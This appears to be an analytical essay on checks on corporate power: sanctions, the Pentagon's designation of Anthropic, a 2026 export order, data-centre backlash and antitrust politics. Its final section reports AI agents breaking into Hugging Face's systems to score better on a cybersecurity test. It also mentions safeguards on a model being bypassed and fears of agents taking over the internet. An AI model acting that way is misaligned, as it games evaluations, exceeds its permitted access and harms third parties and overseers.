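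The government has also loosened export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of some advanced chips to China. The government keeps an export control only while it values the control more than what it could get by giving it up.

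### How often sanctions succeed

Researchers have mostly studied sanctions against countries. The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, first published in 1985 and now in its third edition. They gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the target had done what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By 1990 they had 40 successes in 115 cases, about a third, and the larger 2007 edition found almost the same rate. Sanctions with modest goals, such as the release of a prisoner, succeeded about half the time.

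In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases that Elliott and her co-authors had counted as successes and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to count. This left a success rate below 5 percent across all the cases in their study. Elliott replied that they had never claimed sanctions achieved these results alone, since governments normally combine them with other pressure.

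The disagreement is largely about whether sanctions have to be sufficient on their own or only have to help. Pape's standard is better for judging whether sanctions could restrain an actor without military force, but it is strict. Both counts also leave out many cases in which a threat was enough. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets who will give in often do so before sanctions are imposed, so the cases researchers study disproportionately involve stubborn targets.

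*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (2020), by Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues, covers a much larger collection of 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. The success rate rose until 1995 and then fell, while governments increasingly turned to financial and travel sanctions. This suggests that targeting did not make sanctions more effective, but governments also increasingly pursued democracy and human rights, which are difficult goals. The database also measures success partly by official statements, in which governments tend to make themselves look good.

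Sanctions can hurt companies. *The Sword and the Shield* (Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, 2020) compared Russian companies that Western governments sanctioned from 2014 with similar companies that were not sanctioned. The sanctioned companies lost about a quarter of their revenue and over half the value of their assets relative to the others. Companies that mattered strategically to the Russian government did better than the rest, probably because it protected them.

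### The Russian oligarchs

Sanctions on Russian billionaires are a more direct test of whether freezing wealth reduces political power. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had frozen more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. Forbes' count of Russian billionaires fell from 117 in 2021 to 83 in 2022, as the war and the sanctions lowered share prices. But by 2025 the count had risen to 140, and their combined wealth was close to its pre-war peak. Some had bought the Russian businesses of departing Western companies at low prices.

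The sanctions were partly intended to make the oligarchs press Vladimir Putin to end the war. Hardly any did so in public. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large bank, condemned the war in April 2022 and said he then had to sell his stake for about 3 percent of its value. His case suggests that the oligarchs needed the Kremlin's goodwill to keep their fortunes, while the Kremlin had much less need of them. The asset freezes may even have deepened that dependence by making Russia the safest place for their money. The oligarchs may have pressed Putin in private, where outsiders could not observe it, but the war continued.

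The results were different for oligarchs whose standing depended on property abroad. Britain listed Roman Abramovich on 10 March 2022, and by the end of May he no longer owned Chelsea football club, his main source of public prominence there. Others protected their assets in time. Andrey Melnichenko passed his ownership of a fertiliser company and a coal company to his wife the day before the EU listed him, and the EU took almost three months to list her too.

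A freeze therefore probably does the most damage to people who gain influence by spending money where the freeze applies. An American technology billionaire who finances super PACs fits that description better than a Russian oligarch. But the 1977 act covers threats from abroad, so a president would normally have no lawful basis for freezing Americans' money because they had become too influential at home.

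### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Governments have other fast powers over domestic companies. The Defense Department had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of them. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

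The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access that day. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban those dealings, but by then law firms had warned contractors to reconsider their relationships with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

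The formal letters followed in early March. This was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that they should have given it notice and a chance to reply first. A hearing might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have disputed the warning in the department's risk assessment that it could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic has no access to the models once the department has installed them, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim. Lin also doubted that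 officials believed their own assessment, since one of them emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other statute, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. On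 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Hegseth presented the dispute as a check on private power, accusing Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. An army that depends on one supplier's terms of service does give that supplier some influence over what it does. But the department could have bought from another supplier, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Ending the contract would have removed the company's influence over the military without a government-wide ban.

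### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later it received a government letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

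The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If true, this is a strong objection to the order, but the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says officials regularly send chip companies such letters about particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without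 receiving its code, is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for research. Some of this extended existing cooperation, but Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were offline, which gave it a strong incentive to make concessions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

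The order seems to have influenced at least one other developer. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June this company announced it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials.

### Why these orders are fast, and what the speed costs

In an antitrust case, the government usually has to convince a judge before the company must change anything. With sanctions and emergency orders, an official needs only to find that a risk exists, without proving an offence or defining a market. Banks, agencies and contractors comply immediately because they fear penalties or lost business. The target then has to sue, and judges hesitate to overrule the executive on national security. In February 2004, OFAC froze the assets of an Oregon charity, the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation. A federal appeals court ruled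 in 2011 that the charity should have received proper notice of the reasons, but upheld the designation.

It sometimes makes sense to act before a hearing, and Judge Lin accepted that the government may do so when a suspected terrorist group could otherwise move its money abroad. She found no such urgency with Anthropic, because the department tests each Claude model itself and decides when to install it. The June order was easier to justify as urgent, since a model that helps people break into computers can do damage within days. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though under a statute with clear and fair procedures. But an order lasting eighteen days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was legal.

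Officials also use these powers against what they regard as a threat, which may have little to do with how powerful a company has become. A developer that accepted all the Pentagon's terms could grow much larger than Anthropic without provoking a designation. If it helped the people in office gain power, those same people would decide whether to use these checks against it. Anthropic makes a narrower version of this argument in its petition, saying that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

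## How public backlash turns into law

When politicians won't restrain a powerful company, voters can pressure them into it or replace them. Most grievances never lead to either. Even when people notice a harm and know whom to blame, they have to organise and convince politicians that they will lose votes if they ignore the problem.

### Why some grievances become laws

Many movements fail because too few people organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group often do nothing for their common interest, since each benefits from a victory whether or not they helped. Suppose a rule transfers $2 billion a year from 100 million households to five companies. Each household loses $20, which hardly justifies an evening at a public hearing, while each company gains $400 million and can afford to spend millions defending the rule.

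A person who cares only about their own gain will take an action costing C if F × V > C, where V is the action's value to the whole group and F is that person's share of it. Each household's share is one hundred-millionth, so an action that cost one household $50 would have to be worth more than $5 billion to all of them together, which is over twice what the rule costs them in a year. Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by compelling people to join or by giving members something that outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance. Small groups with a lot at stake need these methods less.

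Public attention can make up for weak organisation. Part of Culpepper's evidence is that managers mostly won disputes over takeover rules, which voters in several rich countries ignored, but did less well over executive pay, where politicians could gain votes by defying them. If he is right, a company can lose much of its political influence within one election cycle without becoming any poorer. But attention fades, often before officials write the detailed rules.

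Karl Polanyi argued more broadly in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that whenever markets expand into things people depend on, such as work and land, society reacts to protect itself. He pointed out that Victorian politicians who disagreed about almost everything else had passed factory and public-health laws as the damage became obvious. He regarded fascism as another form of this reaction. His claim describes many reforms well, but it is little help in predicting when a reaction will come or what form it will take.

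### From the Grange to the Clayton Act

Midwestern farmers after the Civil War often had access to only one railroad, which could charge them more for a short journey than it charged others for a long one. The Grange, founded in 1867 by the government clerk Oliver Kelley, began as a lodge for farming families. It offered suppers, lectures and discounts on machinery, the sort of private benefits Olson had in mind. After the financial panic of 1873, it grew to more than 750,000 members.

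Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed laws to limit what railroads or grain warehouses could charge. Farmers got the credit, but the historian George Miller argued in *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971) that merchants in towns with unfavourable rates did much to get them passed. That would fit Olson's theory, since a grain merchant had far more money at stake than a single farmer.

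By the time the Supreme Court upheld the laws in 1877, Wisconsin had repealed most of its own. In 1886 the Court ruled that states couldn't regulate rates on journeys that crossed their borders. Congress responded in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act, which some railroad managers welcomed because they hoped it would stop price wars. The act created a commission, but the Court confirmed in 1897 that it couldn't set rates. Congress didn't give it the power to cap what farmers paid until 1906, thirty-three years after the panic.

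The Sherman Act had a similar history. By 1888 farmers' alliances were spreading through the South and West, and both main parties had condemned the trusts in their platforms. Congress passed the act in 1890 with a single vote against it. The near-unanimity may have reflected strong public pressure, but the law was also easy to vote for because it left the courts to decide what it meant. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the Sugar Trust keep about 98 percent of American refining, ruling that manufacturing wasn't interstate commerce. More than 1,800 firms disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904, according to Naomi Lamoreaux's *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985).

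Farmers and their allies founded the People's Party, known as the Populists, which won 8.5 percent of the presidential vote in 1892. The Populists wanted an income tax, the direct election of senators and public ownership of the railroads. Their party faded after the candidate it shared with the Democrats lost in 1896, but other politicians took up many of its ideas during the Progressive Era. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, after an inquiry revealed that insurance companies had secretly helped fund Theodore Roosevelt's campaign. The income tax and direct election of senators followed in 1913, and Congress passed the Clayton Act and created the FTC in 1914.

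Historians disagree about who deserves credit for these reforms. A common account emphasises journalists and middle-class reformers in the cities, but Elizabeth Sanders argued in *Roots of Reform* (1999) that representatives of farming regions supplied most of the votes. The Populist party had collapsed well before most of its programme became law.

### The campaign against chain stores

The next large backlash against business targeted companies that were popular with their customers. A&P, the largest grocery chain, had nearly 16,000 American stores by 1930. It bought in bulk, offered few services and charged less than most independent grocers. Those grocers and the wholesalers who supplied them lost business and blamed the chains. They worked in every congressional district and already belonged to trade associations.

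Opponents of chain stores won first in the states. In 1929 Indiana began taxing chains $3 a year for their first store and $25 for each store beyond the twentieth. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1931, and more than half the states taxed chains at some point before the Second World War. In 1935 a congressional investigation revealed that A&P was receiving about $8 million a year from suppliers in advertising allowances and brokerage fees. In response, a lawyer for the wholesale grocers drafted the bill that became the Robinson-Patman Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed in June 1936.

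The act forbids suppliers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods when this may harm competition. If a miller sold flour to a corner shop at $1.00 a bag, it generally couldn't sell the same flour to A&P at 90 cents unless the discount reflected lower costs or matched a rival's offer. The miller could comply by charging everyone $1.00, which would help the corner shop compete but cost A&P's customers money.

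Most later reviews concluded that the Robinson-Patman Act protected independent shops more than consumers. Thomas Ross, in *Winners and Losers under the Robinson-Patman Act* (1984), estimated its effects from share prices and found that grocery chains appeared to lose value. The Justice Department concluded in 1977 that the act discouraged price cuts and raised consumer prices, and a bipartisan commission recommended repeal in 2007. Defenders reply that the act protected independent shops because Congress wanted it to. They also say that suppliers may recover a big buyer's discount by charging small buyers more. There is little direct evidence on what shoppers paid, but a law that made discounts risky is unlikely to have made groceries cheaper.

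The campaign didn't stop the chains. Because the state taxes rose with the number of stores, they gave A&P another reason to replace small shops with supermarkets. Between 1936 and 1941 it closed more than half its stores and still increased its sales. Voters were less hostile to the chains than legislators were. In November 1936 Californians rejected a chain-store tax that their legislature had passed the year before. A much harsher federal tax failed in Congress in 1940.

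### Public opinion on AI

Americans were worried about AI for years before many of them thought of it as a political issue. Pew Research Center asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was 52 percent in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

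People came to care more about AI in 2026. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026 and 21 percent in October, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Culpepper's theory treats this kind of shift as dangerous for business. But 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, so a politician could still ignore AI and do well on other issues.

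Support for regulation is very broad when pollsters don't mention a personal sacrifice. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. A slower industry may not seem like much of a sacrifice to people who already think it is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view in late September. In the same survey, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest split almost evenly between the two or had no preference. Voters who want stricter rules therefore have no obvious party to reward, although either party could try to win them over.

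### Opposition to data centres

Data centres have given this general unease a local target. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 about "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, 71 percent were opposed, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. According to a Heatmap Pro poll covered by TechRadar, strong support for data centres fell from 13 percent to 4 percent in a year.

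Olson's problem is much smaller for data centres than for AI in general. The neighbours of a proposed data centre expect noise, heavy water use and higher electricity bills. They know which company to blame, and a few dozen of them can fill the room when the county board votes. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

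Estimates of how much these groups have stopped vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch's second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion of outright cancellations. The climate company Relae found only half as much for the same quarter, with 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other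 five.

The dollar figures are rough, partly because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Some cancelled projects might never have opened anyway, and a developer can often try again in another county. The opposition has not stopped the boom, as Heatmap expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion this year on data centres and AI. Still, it found that about half the projects that met local backlash this year were cancelled. Their opponents did better than most antitrust plaintiffs do against large technology companies, and got results faster than any of them.

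The November elections gave politicians more reason to worry. Data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. These places were not a random sample, since towns where nobody objects have no reason to hold a vote.

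Georgia's election also gave Democrats control of the state's electricity regulator, the Public Service Commission, for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Data centres' effect on utility bills had been a major issue there for the previous two years, Ruddock writes, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in construction. But in Utah's June primary, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who attacked him over a huge proposed data centre that he had declined to oppose, Axios reported.

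### What is law and what is only proposed

State legislators and members of Congress introduced almost 400 data-centre bills in the twelve months to August 2026, according to *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026). Most bills never pass, and some would encourage construction, though the share offering new incentives fell to 11 percent, from about 32 percent in Bernard's earlier count.

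| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Local bans and restrictions on data centres | Law in more than 100 places by August; voters added more in November |
| New York's pause on state environmental permits for large data centres | In force since July, by executive order |
| Texas's halt to new grid connections for data centres | Imposed during 2026, pending an audit |
| Pennsylvania's standards for data centres | Enacted |
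| Maine's temporary moratorium | Passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor |
| Statewide moratoriums elsewhere | Bills in at least 15 states by August, including some of those above |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on AI safety | Signed in 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress in September; not passed |

The figures for local restrictions and state bills come from McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm alert. New York's order is the first statewide moratorium of its kind, but it is limited. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 14 July. It covers projects that could use at least 50 megawatts and lasts until officials finish an environmental study. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner (2026) point out that the order sets no deadline. The order is also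 narrower than a bill the legislature had passed, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A governor can end an executive order much more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

Public backlash has so far restricted data centers much more than AI systems or the companies that make them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law is similar. Both laws passed in 2025, before AI became a leading concern for many voters, and neither limits how large or influential a developer may become.

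The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would outlaw AI systems far more capable than humans, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Over half of US voters in one October survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and a new version would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

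### Whether voters would keep their leverage

In all these histories, politicians had to care what ordinary people wanted. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that AI could weaken this need without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI system. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies and police forces, which has given even selfish rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax the companies running it and depend much less on everybody else. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored or manipulated the results would have less to fear from strikes, tax revolts or soldiers who refused orders.

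In 2023, for example, Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers.

Oil provides a partial test, since a government with large oil revenues also needs its citizens' taxes less. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them. This is some comfort for established democracies, but even Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and army, so oil has never removed the dependence on people that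 Kulveit and his co-authors worry about losing.

Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Legal rights can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage of their own. But pensioners have working children, and their governments still depend on the work of the majority. Nobody knows how well voting rights would hold up if almost no one's work was needed.

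*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different part of the argument, the assumption in scenarios like this one that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The data-centre fights give reason to doubt it, because people have begun to resist while politicians still need their votes and companies still need their labour. But the resistance would have to slow AI development itself or change who controls it, and cancelling projects in some counties has so far done neither.

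### Gains that benefit customers

History suggests that a company can provoke a backlash even if it grows by offering cheap and useful AI. Thomas DiLorenzo argued in *The Origins of Antitrust* (1985) that the industries accused of being trusts in the 1880s had mostly been expanding output and cutting prices. A&P also charged less than its rivals. The organised anger came largely from people whose livelihoods were at risk, and they found allies among voters who disliked big business for other reasons.

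Workers might drive the backlash this time, as the grocers did before. In June 2026, 71 percent of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Even people who like AI seem to want rules for it. Navigator found that 62 percent of frequent users wanted more regulation.

Displaced workers would be harder to organise than the grocers, who were in one trade and faced the same few competitors. An AI developer with modest shares of many markets might displace translators one year and accountants the next, and the accountants would probably blame the firm that dismissed them rather than the developer whose product replaced them. If most people were also getting cheaper services, a politician would have little to gain by taking up any one group's cause. A backlash over jobs could still come, particularly if many occupations suffered at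 once. But people would be reacting to lost income, and a developer that shared its profits generously could calm them while keeping all its power.

### Anger at the wrong target

A backlash can also restrain the wrong people. Federal judges applied the Sherman Act to striking railway workers in the 1890s, years before the government used it to break up Standard Oil. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a union boycott of a hat maker came under the act. Opposition to data centres may have a similar but milder effect. A pause on new permits applies only to new data centres, so it could make existing ones more valuable and help the companies that already have the most computing power.

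Politicians can also use public anger to gain power for themselves. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that voters in 13 western European countries were more likely to vote for radical-right parties if their jobs were more exposed to robots. Such parties can govern within the law, but courts, elections and press freedom have tended to deteriorate under populist leaders. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found this in *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), which examined 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900, on the left and the right.

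Supporters of the campaign against chain stores included Huey Long, who dominated Louisiana as governor and then senator. In 1934 his allies in the legislature taxed chains according to how many stores they had nationwide, so A&P paid the top rate. That same year they put a special tax on the state's larger newspapers, nearly all of which opposed him. The Supreme Court struck down the newspaper tax in 1936, five months after Long was assassinated.

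## How firms under a check can weaken it

A company that faces a check on its power can try to persuade the people responsible for it to relax the check. If it succeeds, it may have more money and influence for the next attempt. The economist Luigi Zingales described this loop in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017).

### The loop between market power and political power

Zingales argues that companies with market power are better at influencing politics than companies in competitive industries. They can use that influence to keep competitors out, which adds to their market power and so to their influence. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Florence.

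Part of the reason is the problem Olson identified, that nobody wants to pay for a benefit everyone shares. Suppose a rule against foreign competitors would be worth $1 billion a year to an industry. If ten equal companies share the market, each would gain $100 million and prefer that the other nine pay for the lobbying. A monopolist would gain the whole $1 billion and have no other company to rely on. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti matched American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found that mergers were associated with more lobbying. That fits the theory, though companies with ambitious plans might merge and lobby more anyway.

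The loop in which profit buys influence and influence protects profit grows without limit only if each round adds at least as much as the one before. Suppose a company gains $100 million in yearly profit, and the influence this buys protects another $40 million, which in turn protects another $16 million, and so on. The total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.4), or about $167 million. Nobody has measured the real ratio of each round to the last, but most companies spend so little on politics that it is probably well below one.

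Zingales thinks the strength of the loop depends on conditions outside the market, including the independence of prosecutors and judges, the state of the media and the rules on campaign money. Rich opponents also help contain it, as when the two AI networks spent millions against each other in New York. In *How EU Markets Became More Competitive Than US Markets* (2018), Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argue that European governments made the EU's competition officials unusually independent because each government feared that another would control them. This is plausible but hard to test by comparing two economies.

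### Political influence on enforcement

The best evidence that politics affects competition law comes from merger reviews. Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao found in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (2020) that companies based in the districts of powerful members of the two congressional committees that oversee the antitrust agencies got more favourable reviews than others. They also used changes in companies' links to politicians that had little to do with the mergers, which makes it less likely that the favoured companies simply proposed better deals. The study doesn't establish that anyone applied pressure. Officials may treat a company leniently because they expect its representative to care.

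*The Political Economy of the Decline of Antitrust Enforcement in the United States* (2022), by Filippo Lancieri, Eric Posner and Zingales, examines the causes of a much larger change, the weakening of antitrust enforcement after the 1960s. They found little sign that voters had asked for it. Judges and officials brought it about, and few of them had expressed doubts about antitrust at their confirmation hearings. Lancieri, Posner and Zingales conclude that big business probably exercised influence behind the scenes.

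The usual explanation for the decline in antitrust enforcement is that economists at the University of Chicago persuaded judges that many antitrust cases protected inefficient companies and raised prices. Lancieri and his co-authors argue that academic ideas mattered mainly where they suited business. Their evidence that the public didn't demand the decline is stronger than their evidence about who did, which is largely circumstantial. Behind-the-scenes influence is hard to document, and some judges may simply have found the economists convincing.

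### Settlements and the independence of the agencies

In 1971 the Justice Department settled three merger cases against the conglomerate ITT and let it keep its most valuable acquisition, an insurance company. An ITT subsidiary had pledged up to $400,000 towards the Republican convention, though nobody ever proved that the department settled in return. White House tapes later revealed that President Nixon had ordered the department to drop an appeal against ITT but soon withdrew the order.

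Congress responded with the Tunney Act of 1974. A judge must now decide whether a settlement of a government antitrust suit is in the public interest, and the company must disclose most of its contacts with officials about the settlement. But the act doesn't apply when the government drops a case, as an appeals court confirmed after Baxter abandoned the IBM suit.

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes computer networking equipment, from buying a competitor, Juniper Networks, for $14 billion. The department settled in June, less than two weeks before trial, and a month later it fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had overridden the antitrust division. The department denied it. The division's head, Gail Slater, left in February 2026. A group of states won permission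 to take part in the judge's review of the settlement, but the companies had completed their deal within days of signing the agreement, so the review could no longer prevent the merger.

States can also limit political influence by continuing a case without the federal government. In March 2026 the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, about a week into a monopolization trial. Most of the states that had joined the suit carried on, and a jury found in their favour in April.

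The FTC's independence is also in dispute, which matters because officials who can lose their jobs over a decision have a reason to consider whom it will offend. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, despite a 1935 Supreme Court decision that protected commissioners from removal over policy. That September the Court let him keep Slaughter out of office while it considered her case.

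Political access doesn't always work, however. Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied the White House for a settlement, but the FTC took the company to trial.

### Suppliers that governments can't replace

A company may also escape punishment without influencing anyone, because the government needs what it sells. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. But Musk's SpaceX was the only American company that could take astronauts to the International Space Station, and the military relied on its rockets. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed the contracts and decided they couldn't end most of them. Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carried the astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours because the government was also one of his most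 important customers.

Prosecutors have had a similar problem with banks. In 2012 HSBC admitted failures that let drug traffickers launder money, but the Justice Department accepted a $1.9 billion settlement and did not seek a conviction. The next year Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy.

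The Pentagon's willingness to blacklist Anthropic suggests that it doesn't yet depend on one AI developer in this way. That could change if one company's models became much better than the rest, or if agencies built years of work around them. The government can protect itself by keeping a second supplier in use, even at extra cost. It would have to start early, because threatening to cancel a contract would have little effect if finding a replacement took three years.

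### The call to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies proposed a limit on their own progress, but competition law was an obstacle to part of the plan. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, then asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary.

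Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

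Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether the developer kept its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

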